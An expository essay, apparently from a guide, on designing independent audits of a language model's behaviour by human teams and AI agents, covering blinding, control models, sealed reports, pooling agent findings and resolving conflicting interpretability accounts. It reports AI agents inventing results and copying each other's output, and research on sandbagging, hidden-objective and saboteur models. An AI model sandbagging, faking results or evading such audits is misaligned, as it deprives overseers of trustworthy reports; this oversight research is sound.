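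The materials can also give away the company's explanation. The question above uses the labels "Set 1" and "Set 2" because "test-like" and "customer-like" would have revealed it. A file name or a ready-made probe for test awareness could do the same, and Aczel and colleagues note that even the way a lead team prepares the data can reveal what it prefers or expects.

Each team's first report should include a guess at the developer's explanation of the behaviour. If every team guesses correctly and says where the idea came from, the developer will know how the explanation leaked. A briefing can also hold back too much, so that a team spends a week rediscovering a known bug.

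### Hiding who commissioned the work

Experts may favour whoever hired them, even if nobody asks them to. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders from identical case files. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The experts scored risk on two scales, and their scores tended to favour the side they thought had hired them. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, report that the effect was clearer on the less standardised scale.

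Otzipka and Volbert found a subtler effect in their own experiment, in which 159 psychologists and psychology students judged the credibility of a statement in an abuse case. Final ratings did not differ significantly by supposed client, but participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the statement more than those working for the accusing side did. A structured method for comparing hypotheses did not remove this difference. They also review an earlier experiment in which letters from opposing clients produced no such bias, so the effect is not dependable.

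The risk of bias in an audit is probably greatest where analysts use the most judgement, such as when they name a feature or decide which result to put on the first page. Fixing a threshold in advance leaves less room for judgement.

The company could stay anonymous by hiring the teams through an intermediary. The teams then can't check for their own conflicts of interest, so the intermediary has to do it. Anonymity is realistic for a model with public weights, but the developer of an unreleased model is usually easy to guess, and a chat model's answers may reveal its developer. If the company can't hide its identity, it should at least pay a fixed fee whatever the result. A summary more favourable to the client than the team's own results would be a sign of bias.

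### Adding control models

A control is a model for which the commissioner already knows the right answer. Unmodified models show how often a team raises false alarms, and models with planted behaviours show how often it misses something real. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute in which a blinded team had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team flagged all three harmless models and classified only one of the five correctly. The organisers had designed the harmless models to be confusing, which made the test hard, but the false alarms would not have been found if the test had included only underperforming models.

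A handful of clean control models can expose a very poor method but cannot measure a team's error rate. A team that wrongly flags 45% of clean models would still clear five in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A team that wrongly flags 26% would clear ten in a row about as often. Each control also takes time the team could spend on the real model.

If the teams are judging stated claims, a false claim about the real model can serve as a control that takes less work. The company could ask whether a random set of eleven heads causes the extra refusals, without saying the set is random. A plausible false claim is a harder test. Karvonen and colleagues took theirs from ideas that their AI investigator had considered worth testing but that turned out to be wrong.

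The teams should not know which models are controls, because they might work harder on the real one. File dates, file sizes and traces left by the training itself can reveal which models are controls. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. Even on unrelated text, the average change in activations often revealed the subject. An AI agent that could see these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only prompt the model.

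Planted behaviours can make a team look better than it is, and they vary a great deal in difficulty. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to show three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. Some versions were still far easier to interpret than others, and the ranking of methods changed with the quirk and the base model. When the researchers passed the quirks to new models by training them on the first models' outputs, the average success rate of activation oracles fell from 41.1% to 16.3%.

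Minder and colleagues found that adding unrelated material to the training mostly removed the traces. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, however, it made the quirk substantially harder to find in two cases, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. They advise using many construction methods and drawing only limited conclusions from any single model's result. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones. But Sheshadri and colleagues, whose models could serve as ready-made controls, also found that detection depended heavily on the training method.

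Natural behaviours may be harder to audit for a more basic reason. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept that the prompt doesn't account for, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so finding it in the activations is little evidence that it caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents three tools that had helped in audits of planted behaviours and asked them to predict whether an edit would change a natural one. None of the tools made the agents' predictions better than reading the transcript alone. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

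The agents could read activations but not alter them, so the result does not cover activation patching or steering. It does make success on planted controls weak evidence of success on the company's question, because nobody planted the gap in refusals. Karvonen and colleagues studied natural behaviours and measured how they respond to edits, so one of these would make a useful extra control. Their investigations cost about $1 to $2 each.

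Controls have failed if every team solves them within an hour, if no team solves any, or if the teams can tell which models are controls. To check for the last problem, each report should include the team's guess about whether its model is a control. When a team flags an unmodified model, the commissioner should check the finding before counting it as a false alarm, because the model may have a real quirk that nobody knew about.

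### Choosing the teams and treating them equally

Before hiring anyone, the commissioner should ask candidates which methods they expect to use, since teams with the same tools can share errors. Aczel and colleagues recommend setting the eligibility criteria before recruitment starts. To get as many different approaches as possible, they suggest choosing analysts who differ in background, favoured theories and interest in the findings. The company might pair a team that has published on test awareness with one that doubts its importance. If both teams' plans depend on the same downloaded sparse autoencoder, the selection has not made their methods different enough.

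Every team should get the same model version, prompts, computing budget and hours, even if some teams don't use all of them. Otherwise, a difference in access can look like a difference in judgement. Taylor and colleagues allowed 160 person-hours for the first phase of their main exercise, counted from when the team received the models. The team could prepare its methods beforehand, which helps when some methods take much longer to set up than others. A referee enforced the rules, and an easier trial round tested the handover and the information barriers. A log of hours and model runs shows whether a team that found nothing had completed its search or run out of time.

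Aczel and colleagues advise requiring analysis plans in advance from all the teams or from none. They add that plans can be counterproductive when the purpose is to see how analysts make choices along the way. For an open search, it makes more sense to fix what counts as a finding and let the teams choose their methods. The commissioner should also write down how it will score the reports before any arrive. A plan is too loose if its author can't name a result that it would rule out.

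### Sealing the first reports

In 1857, the Royal Asiatic Society asked four scholars to independently translate the same newly found Assyrian inscription. Their translations matched closely, which was strong evidence that scholars had deciphered the language. The match would have been much weaker evidence if the four had compared drafts.

Aczel and colleagues likewise recommend that analysts not discuss their analyses until everyone has submitted a first report. Each report should contain the results, the code, the conclusion and an explanation of how the conclusion follows from the results. They suggest that analysts also record the approaches they considered and rejected, and confirm that they did not communicate with other teams about the analysis. In the study of 100 claims, the organisers locked each analyst's first conclusion before giving instructions for the second task. Analysts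 could change the first submission only if the organisers asked for missing information.

A referee should hold the reports until the last one arrives, because a developer who reads Team A's early report may start asking Team B different questions. This means the developer has to wait for the slowest team. If a finding suggests immediate danger, the referee should tell the developer at once and record what else the disclosure revealed.

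Teams can also partly blind their first exchange. Aczel and colleagues suggest letting analysts see one another's steps and code before they learn who did the work or what the results were, since people may lose confidence when they see that a more senior colleague disagrees. Teams can then correct real mistakes, keeping both the original and revised reports on file. If Team C drops its explanation after reading Team A's code, it should be able to name the error or new experiment that changed its mind. If it can't, it has probably deferred to Team A, and its sealed report is the better record of what it found.

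## Using AI agents as some of the teams

Once a human team has read the other teams' reports, it can't examine the same model again without knowing what they found, but researchers can start any number of AI agents from the same initial state, with no memory of earlier runs. Anthropic pointed out this difference in its 2025 work on automated auditing.

This also lets a commissioner change one thing and keep everything else the same. The company with the puzzling refusals could give 200 agents a briefing that includes its own explanation and another 200 the same briefing without it. If 60% of the first group and 35% of the second blamed test recognition, the company's explanation would almost certainly be the cause of the difference, because chance rarely produces a gap above 10 points between groups of that size. With only 20 agents per group, chance could produce a gap of 30 points.

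Agents are also cheap. *When AI Analysts Disagree* had 150 agents work through three rounds of analysis in roughly 25 hours for $1,558 in total, or about $10 each. The human study it imitated, by Menkveld and colleagues, took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work.

### How much agents disagree

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave agents three questions, each with its own dataset. One was the football question about skin tone and red cards. Another asked whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, using data from a randomised trial. The third used American election surveys to ask whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that better match their declared ideology. For each question, every agent had to estimate the same specified quantity but could choose its own method.

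The agents ran on four language models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from the Qwen family. Bertran and colleagues also used five versions of the briefing. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, one described it as implausible, one asked for supporting analyses within normal practice, and one openly encouraged the agent to try many analyses in search of a significant result.

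Another AI model read the full transcripts of the 4,946 runs and passed only 67% of them. Faults in the rejected runs included invented results and estimates of the wrong quantity. In early trials, some agents recalled the published football findings instead of analysing the data. The rejection rate ranged from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 48% for Qwen3 Coder. Even with a neutral briefing, the rate averaged 23%, so someone who orders ten agent reports should expect to discard two or three.

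The runs that passed the check still often reached opposite conclusions, and their estimates on the television question ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical briefing and the one that encouraged a search for significance, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. The check removed more than half of the runs with the most aggressive briefing, which narrowed these gaps but did not close them.

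Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. This is mildly reassuring for a company that accidentally reveals its own explanation, but Bertran and colleagues told their agents exactly what to estimate. An agent in an open search has to decide what to look for, so a hint could influence it much more.

The 150 agents in *When AI Analysts Disagree* tested six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund between 2015 and 2024. The non-standard error (the spread of the middle half of the estimates) ranged from 0.4 to 10.7 percentage points a year. For four of the six hypotheses, this spread was more than three times the statistical uncertainty in a typical agent's estimate.

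For one hypothesis, the choice to measure trading volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance between agents. Agents that used dollars typically found that volume rose by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. A single choice explained 88% of the variance for a second hypothesis and 62% for a third, but no single choice explained more than 21% for the other three. A commissioner therefore can't count on resolving a disagreement by finding one decisive step.

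The agents also tried fewer methods than the human teams. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams chose, although the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. For market efficiency, 87% of the agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one standard measure, while every agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 used another.

In a check with OpenAI's models, 34 of 35 agents counted shares, and the non-standard error for trading volume fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. This narrow range was misleading, because someone who had used only those agents would have thought the question nearly settled.

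### Letting agents read each other's work

In the second round of the experiment, each agent received written reviews from other AI agents and could revise its analysis. Although 42% of agents changed how they measured something, the spread of estimates barely changed, because about as many agents moved their estimates away from the middle as towards it. In the original finance study, the human teams' estimates had converged after peer review.

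In the third round, the agents saw the five top-rated reports. The spread then fell by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same type of measure, but much of this drop came from imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a convincing argument for one measure, most of the switching should have been in one direction.

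Agents may copy each other even when nobody shows them the other reports. In trial runs without isolation, some found other agents' output and copied it. Telling agents not to look is therefore not enough, and sealing the first reports requires a technical barrier, such as a separate container for each agent with no shared storage.

Discussion among agents can also bury a correct minority view. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested groups of four agents by dividing the facts about a decision among them. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, and each fact that favoured the right option was known to only one agent. With most of the models tested, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, although one agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 reached about 85%. An agent that is the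 only one to find a backdoor is in a similar position, so it should send its report to the referee before any group discussion.

### Listing the choices instead of sampling them

Many of the 150 agents rediscovered the same few options. To avoid this, *When AI Analysts Disagree* proposes "agentic multiverse analysis", in which agents build and run a declared multiverse. One agent reads a study and its data and lists every analytical choice it can find. A second rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid and picks the appropriate statistical test before any results exist. A third runs the combinations of valid options, and a fourth checks the code, so no agent checks its own work.

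The method produced 1,755 estimates from ten published papers in a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper. In two papers, no combination preserved both the direction and the statistical significance of the published result. For any one result, at most 78% of combinations preserved both. The code reviews found five errors serious enough to invalidate results and about 40 other major problems. In one case, an agent had presented an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and the reviewing agent caught it before a person looked at the code.

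These survival rates depend heavily on the agent that decides what is valid. In three papers, it rated the original researchers' main choice as invalid, and it often required a stricter statistical test than they had used. Specialists could dispute some of those decisions.

For the company's audit, agents could list the choices in the patching experiment, and a second group could reject combinations that don't answer the question. This would make a grid like Mahale's much easier to build for a new behaviour. The human teams should be able to add to the list before any experiments run, because the agents might miss an idea like Team C's.

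### Pooling several investigations

The best-known test of agents as auditors reuses a model with a hidden objective that four human teams had investigated in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Anthropic later gave this model to an agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. According to notes by Boyer (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the model had 53 biases, such as always preferring recipes with chocolate. The agent had to trace them to their root cause in synthetic training documents.

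A single agent succeeded in 13% of runs, and agents often fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Boyer reports that the combining agent started from ten reports. If each report independently has a 13% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75.

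The pooled system did only about as well as four independent runs would if someone always recognised a correct report. Even if each run has only a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten independent runs should produce a correct report 65% of the time.

This gap probably arose because the combining agent often failed to recognise the correct report among nine or so wrong ones. Shared errors are an unlikely explanation. All ten agents examined the same model from the same starting point, so the 13% already reflects whatever they all found difficult. Their runs differed only by random variation, unlike those in AuditBench, where some behaviours were much harder to find than others. About three-quarters of the batches should therefore have contained a correct report.

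Neither percentage is a good forecast for another audit. Anthropic had used this exercise while developing the agent, which may have inflated the results, and newer models would probably do better. The ratio between the two percentages is more informative, because it shows how much a weak method of combining reports can waste.

Pooling audits also helped in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025). The agents had to tell whether a customer had trained a model for harmful purposes, and were tested on eight kinds of attack and five harmless models. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases, a single agent that could read the training data and question the model caught 20.3% of the attacks, while a system that pooled ten such audits caught 50.7%. A single agent with the full set of tools caught 56.2%, so adding tools helped slightly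 more than pooling ten audits did. These figures are rough, because for the single agents the 1% threshold corresponds to one false alarm in 100 audits.

Neither of these tests pooled agents built on different companies' models. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this in a different kind of audit, where five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic looked for errors in 50 bioinformatics test questions. The best single model found 13 of the 24 problems that human experts had already identified, while the five models together found 20, for less than $15.

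Based on their individual success rates, the five models would together have found about 23 problems if they had missed problems independently. They found slightly fewer, which suggests that the problems they missed were different enough to make combining the models useful. Tu and colleagues don't compare the pool with five runs of the best model, though, so some of the gain may have come from making more attempts.

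The rule for combining the findings mattered as much as the number of models. Counting only problems that at least three models found would have left 11, fewer than the best model found alone. Counting every finding meant sorting through 383 reports, many of them duplicates or unrelated to the experts' list. Reviewing the 272 that didn't match the list took under an hour because a person could compare each one with the text of the question, whereas checking a claim about a model's internals could take days.

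The experts also failed to flag a problem that all five models noticed. One question's official solution silently discarded two samples.

### Whether copies count as separate teams

Two agents built on the same model differ only in their instructions, tools and random variation. Anthropic calls such agents "low variance". In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name, although they could have chosen almost any name. If one agent makes a bad decision, many others will probably make it too.

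Copies of the same model can find different things when given different instructions. In a search for software vulnerabilities, one set of Claude Mythos Preview agents worked separately on assigned sections of code, while another set shared a forum and chose where to look. The first set found 21 vulnerabilities and the second found 266, with 12 in common. Anthropic describes the two methods as largely complementary. The first set did miss most of the second set's vulnerabilities, but the second set found more than half of the first set's. The second set also used about four times as much computation.

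Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

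Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but after allowing for accuracy the difference was only about two percentage points on the first set and seven on the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure of similarity. Better agents may therefore find more problems but be less independent of one another.

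However, random guessing is a low standard for independence. Question writers often include one tempting wrong answer, which would attract people as well as models. Some official answers may also be wrong, in which case two good models would both give the correct answer and be marked wrong. The 60% figure therefore overstates how often models share a flaw in reasoning.

A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. At 0.78, three models would be worth only about 1.2 independent ones. But the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and all three models faced the same outcomes. Suppose every model correctly gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, and 70 of the events happen. The models' errors would be perfectly correlated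 even though no model had made a mistake. Much of the measured correlation could come from outcomes that nobody could have predicted.

None of these studies measures agents that investigate a model's internals. A commissioner can measure the overlap directly by running agents from several companies on the same models with planted behaviours and recording which behaviours each one misses. If two kinds of agent miss the same behaviours, they should count as little more than one team, even if different companies made them.

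### Auditing a model from the same family

The company's agent may be built on an earlier version of the model it is auditing. Kim and colleagues show why this is risky. They had models grade other models' answers and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A grader accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given that answer too. Similarly, an agent that is more cautious with test-like prompts might not find the same behaviour odd in the model it audits.

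The screening by Bertran and colleagues shows how hard such favouritism is to identify. Their checker, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected 5% of the neutral runs by agents built on that same model but 29% of those by agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku belongs to the same family, so a simple preference for Claude can't explain the difference. Sonnet may have favoured its own way of working, or the Sonnet agents' analyses may have been better. A second checker from another company would have helped distinguish these explanations.

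A developer's own agents can still be useful. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with Anthropic's automated auditing agent identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they did. Researchers had also added the problems deliberately, so the exercise provides little evidence about whether an agent can find flaws that it and its target have both had since their original training. AuditBench doesn't settle this either, because its Claude agent audited versions of Meta's Llama.

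At least some of the agents should therefore run on another company's model. If the audited model is unreleased, this could mean sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. The developer can avoid that by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model may be a weaker auditor.

### Dividing the work between agents and people

Agents are well suited to tasks with a clear test of success. They can edit 400 prompts and count the refusals, run every combination in a multiverse analysis, or check whether another team's code produces the numbers in its report. They are also useful for repeating an open-ended search many times, if someone can check the leads. A 13% success rate may be acceptable at about $10 a run, but Anthropic's investigations took three to eight hours each, according to Boyer, and checking a false lead can cost far more than the run that produced it.

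People are still needed where success is hard to define. Boyer reports that Anthropic's agents failed to recognise subtle or subjective misbehaviour and had practical weaknesses, such as losing track of a long task. When the investigating agent examined models in actual use, it found harmful content but missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail. People should also write the question, decide which disputed methods are acceptable, and suggest explanations that the agents have left out. Anthropic warns that a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor equally, because agents fail in ways that people wouldn't.

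The company could keep its two human teams and use agents as a third. It might run ten agents on one company's model and ten on another's, with the same neutral briefing and no access to one another's files. The twenty reports would count as two teams at most. If eighteen agents attributed the refusals to formal wording, the company would have learned mainly that these models tend to give that answer. If one of the other two named a different cause and reported an experiment that changed the refusal rate, a person should rerun that experiment before anyone counts how many reports support each cause.

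## Checking whether two explanations really conflict

When two teams name different causes, they may disagree about the model, or they may have described the same thing differently. In the best-documented dispute of this kind, researchers took more than a year to find out which was true, even though the network had only one hidden layer.

### Two accounts of one small network

The network's task was to combine rearrangements of five cards in a row. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. The network receives the labels of two rearrangements, *a* and *b*, and must give the label of the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both, written *ab*. (Mathematicians call the 120 rearrangements a group and combining them multiplication.) The labels don't show where any card goes, so the network has to learn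 from examples how the rearrangements combine. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible questions, and the trained networks answer practically all of them correctly.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign each rearrangement *g* a matrix ρ(*g*), a square table of numbers, so that ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). On this account, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores every possible answer *c* by computing

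tr(ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹)),

where *c*⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes *c*, and tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *c* = *ab*.

Chughtai and colleagues had four kinds of evidence for their account. The formula, applied to two families of matrices, accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. The input and output weights consisted almost entirely of the same two families. The researchers could also extract ρ(*ab*) from the hidden layer. Removing the parts they considered essential destroyed the network's performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

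Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it works by elimination. In their account, a typical neuron checks whether a particular card could be in a particular position. Each of the two inputs contributes a number to the neuron, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on how it moves one card. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the combined rearrangement puts, say, card 5 in position 1, so any other total rules out that placement. Together, the checks for all 25 pairs of card and position identify the answer. The set of all rearrangements that put a given card in a given position is an example of a coset.

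Stander and colleagues then checked whether their own account could also explain the evidence for matrix multiplication. The output scores fitted both accounts, because the number of cosets that two rearrangements share correlates with the matrix formula. The removal experiments also fitted both. The remaining evidence was the presence of matrices in the weights and of their multiplication in the hidden layer, but Stander and colleagues could find neither, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

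They also ran new experiments on 128 networks. These networks' neurons turn negative totals into zero, so each neuron misses some of the cases it should rule out. If the network works by elimination, it should do better when the neurons use the absolute value instead, which is positive for any total other than zero. Accuracy rose from 99.99% to 100%, and the loss, a finer measure of error, fell. Reversing the sign of both inputs' contributions made no difference, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. The elimination account predicts all of these results. The matrix account makes no prediction about absolute values, so that result supports elimination more than it refutes matrix multiplication.

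Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each group had described part of the same structure. The matrices are there, but they act on a small set of learned vectors, which both groups had missed, and they only shuffle those vectors among themselves. In the main example there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each rearrangement of the cards shuffles the vectors in the same way. Because there are only five vectors, an input can contribute at most five different numbers to a neuron, which is the pattern Stander and colleagues had noticed.

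To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues tested whether each could support a proof about the network's accuracy. A computer can measure the accuracy exactly by trying all 14,400 questions, which requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should let a program guarantee a minimum accuracy with less work, for example by showing that the network treats many questions alike. The program allows for every difference between the real network and the explanation's idealised version of it, so the guarantee is true even if the explanation is wrong, although it may be weak.

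Using the new account, Wu and colleagues obtained a guarantee three times faster than by trying every question, and for 45% of the networks they guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. They couldn't obtain any useful guarantee using only the earlier accounts. For the other 55% of networks, their own account may be incomplete, or the proof may be too loose. They also wrote the proofs for the earlier accounts themselves, and someone else might have written better ones.

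An audit of a language model can't copy this test, because nobody can list all the possible prompts. But it can apply the same principle by crediting an explanation for what people can conclude from it without running the model.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that both original papers had passed peer review and looked credible. They blame the confusion on inconsistent methods. Since the task and the type of network were the same, the groups must have differed in what they looked for and what they accepted as evidence. Lan and colleagues propose tracking which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. With such a record in this case, researchers could have seen much sooner that the output scores supported both accounts.

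### When many explanations pass the same tests

Before measuring how circuits vary with the prompts, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests single out one explanation. If several incompatible explanations meet the same criteria, the evidence cannot pick one, which is called non-identifiability. The researchers looked for this in networks small enough that they could list the candidate circuits and try each one.

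One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. When the researchers ran every possible circuit by itself, 85 of them gave the right answer every time. They then asked which logical operation, such as AND or OR, each neuron in those circuits could be performing. Each of the 85 circuits had, on average, about 536 interpretations that fitted its activations, or roughly 45,500 in total.

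They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two ways of building XOR from simpler operations and searching the network for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test a match, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms had matches that passed this test perfectly, 159 in total.

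When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers of their networks from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation, and preferring the simplest still left more than one.

For the company with the puzzling refusals, this means Team A's explanation could pass every standard test without ruling out Team C's. It doesn't mean that a large language model has hundreds of thousands of equally good explanations for each behaviour, because XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from small amounts of added noise, which gives a wrong explanation few chances to fail. Auditors of a language model can always write another prompt to test an explanation. Networks trained on several logical operations at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four operations, and language models learn a huge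 number of tasks.

The problem may well persist in larger models too. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

Méloux and colleagues define "incompatible" strictly, so the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons counts as two conflicting explanations. A company that only wants to know which property of a prompt raises refusals could accept either explanation, but one that plans to remove the mechanism would need to know which neurons to change. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the practical view that an explanation may only need to support good predictions and control. An auditor should therefore ask whether the surviving explanations differ on anything that affects the decision.

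### Different circuits, possibly the same computation

Two of the studies of circuit discovery seem to disagree about whether different circuits do different things. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models read a sequence of words that partly repeated and had to copy the word that had come next the first time. Four versions of the task each used words from a different frequency range in the training data, and a fifth mixed them. Circuits for rare words had somewhat different edges from circuits for common words, which could suggest that the models copy them in different ways.

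Makou and colleagues took the edges that every version's circuit shared and added the edges found in only one version. The added edges improved accuracy on the other versions by 81% to 97% as much as on the version they came from. The researchers also copied the internal state from a prompt with rare words into a prompt with common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the output matched the prompt that supplied the state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly the same rate as when both prompts were of the same kind.

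These results would mean little if the method found the same mechanism everywhere, so Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six of the networks, direct removal experiments confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

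Mahale considered whether the circuits in the 15,840-analysis grid might also be interchangeable, and concluded that they were not. If two circuits carry out the same computation, they should tend to get the same prompts right. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. But circuits that are usually right will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

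κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For example, two unrelated circuits that are each right on 72% of prompts would agree on

0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.597

of them. If they actually agreed on 60.3%, kappa would be 0.006/0.403, or about 0.015. That is also the figure Mahale reports, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right said almost nothing about which ones another would.

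The choice of test probably explains much of the apparent contradiction. Makou and colleagues also found low kappa for circuits they consider interchangeable, near zero for pairs from the same frequency range and 0.15 to 0.27 for pairs from different ranges. Yet raw agreement in the four larger models was 78% to 93%. When circuits are right about nine times in ten, kappa depends on a small number of errors, which may come from noise in how the algorithm selected the edges. Two circuits can therefore use the same method and still make different errors, so a kappa near zero is weak evidence that they work differently.

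The two studies also selected their circuits differently. For their main comparison, Makou and colleagues used one algorithm and one way of replacing activations, and chose a threshold for each model that gave a reasonably faithful circuit. Mahale varied all three, and about a third of the resulting circuits had only ten edges. Circuits of that size were right on about 51% of prompts, about what guessing between the two names would give. The correct answers of two such circuits would coincide only by chance, whatever mechanism the full model uses. Poor circuits can't fully explain the low agreement, though, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even at the sizes where circuits were right 95% of the time.

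The task may also matter. Copying a repeated sequence seems to rely on one well-known mechanism in these models. For completing a sentence with the right name, Makou and colleagues cite evidence of backup attention heads and of different circuits for different sentence templates. So some of Mahale's circuits may really produce the answer in different ways.

The best way to settle the question would be to run the transfer tests from Makou and colleagues on Mahale's circuits that perform well. For now, the two studies support compatible warnings that different edges don't prove different mechanisms and that circuits with similar accuracy may not be interchangeable.

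### Testing two rival reports

These cases suggest that someone from outside the company's three teams should choose and run the tests, since each team will naturally think of experiments that suit its own explanation.

Each team should restate its claim in the same form, naming the property of the prompt that matters, the components that carry its effect, the size of the effect on refusals, and the prompts to which the claim applies. This may show that Team B's heads feed Team A's signal. The referee should then check whether the rival explanation also predicts each piece of evidence, as Stander and colleagues did. For instance, the accuracy of Team A's probe doesn't count against Team C's explanation, because the probe may be detecting formal wording.

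Team A should repeat its measurements on Team C's prompts, and Team C should do the same with Team A's, with both teams using the same rules for scoring a refusal. If each result appears only on the prompts of the team that reported it, both teams may be right, but about different situations.

**One check is to run each team's components on the other team's cases.** In the opening example, copying in the output of Team B's eleven heads raised refusals from 60% to 81%, a rise of 21 percentage points. Suppose the same operation on Team C's prompts raises refusals by 19 points. The transfer rate is then 19/21, or about 90%. If refusals rise by only two points, the rate is about 10%, and the heads probably matter only for the kind of prompt that Team B studied.

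The company needs baselines for these rates. Team B could repeat its search on fresh samples of its own prompts, which would show how much the result varies when nothing important has changed. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three such repetitions for circuits. The company could also measure the transfer rate between two behaviours known to depend on different components, where it should be low.

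If the teams have proposed full circuits, the referee should keep only the connections they named. Makou and colleagues found that leaving on all the outgoing connections of each named component raised the accuracy of an incomplete circuit by 22 to 85 percentage points. An increase that large could make two quite different circuits both appear to explain the behaviour.

Disabling components can also mislead, because a model may have a backup route. Suppose disabling Team A's components narrows the 30-point gap in refusals by four points and disabling Team C's narrows it by six, so both explanations look weak. If disabling both sets narrows the gap by 26 points, each set probably compensates when the other is disabled, and the teams have found two routes to the same behaviour.

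**Ask for predictions about a new experiment.** The most useful experiment is one for which the explanations predict different results. In the company's original prompts, placeholder names and formal wording mostly appear together, so an editor could separate them. Before anyone runs the model, the teams might predict these refusal rates:

| New prompts | Teams A and B | Team C |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder names, casual wording | 90% | 60% |
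| Realistic details, formal wording | 60% | 90% |

Rates of 88% and 63% would support Teams A and B. Rates of 76% and 74% would suggest that both properties matter and each team has found part of the cause. If a team says its explanation makes no prediction, the referee should record that instead of counting it as a failure.

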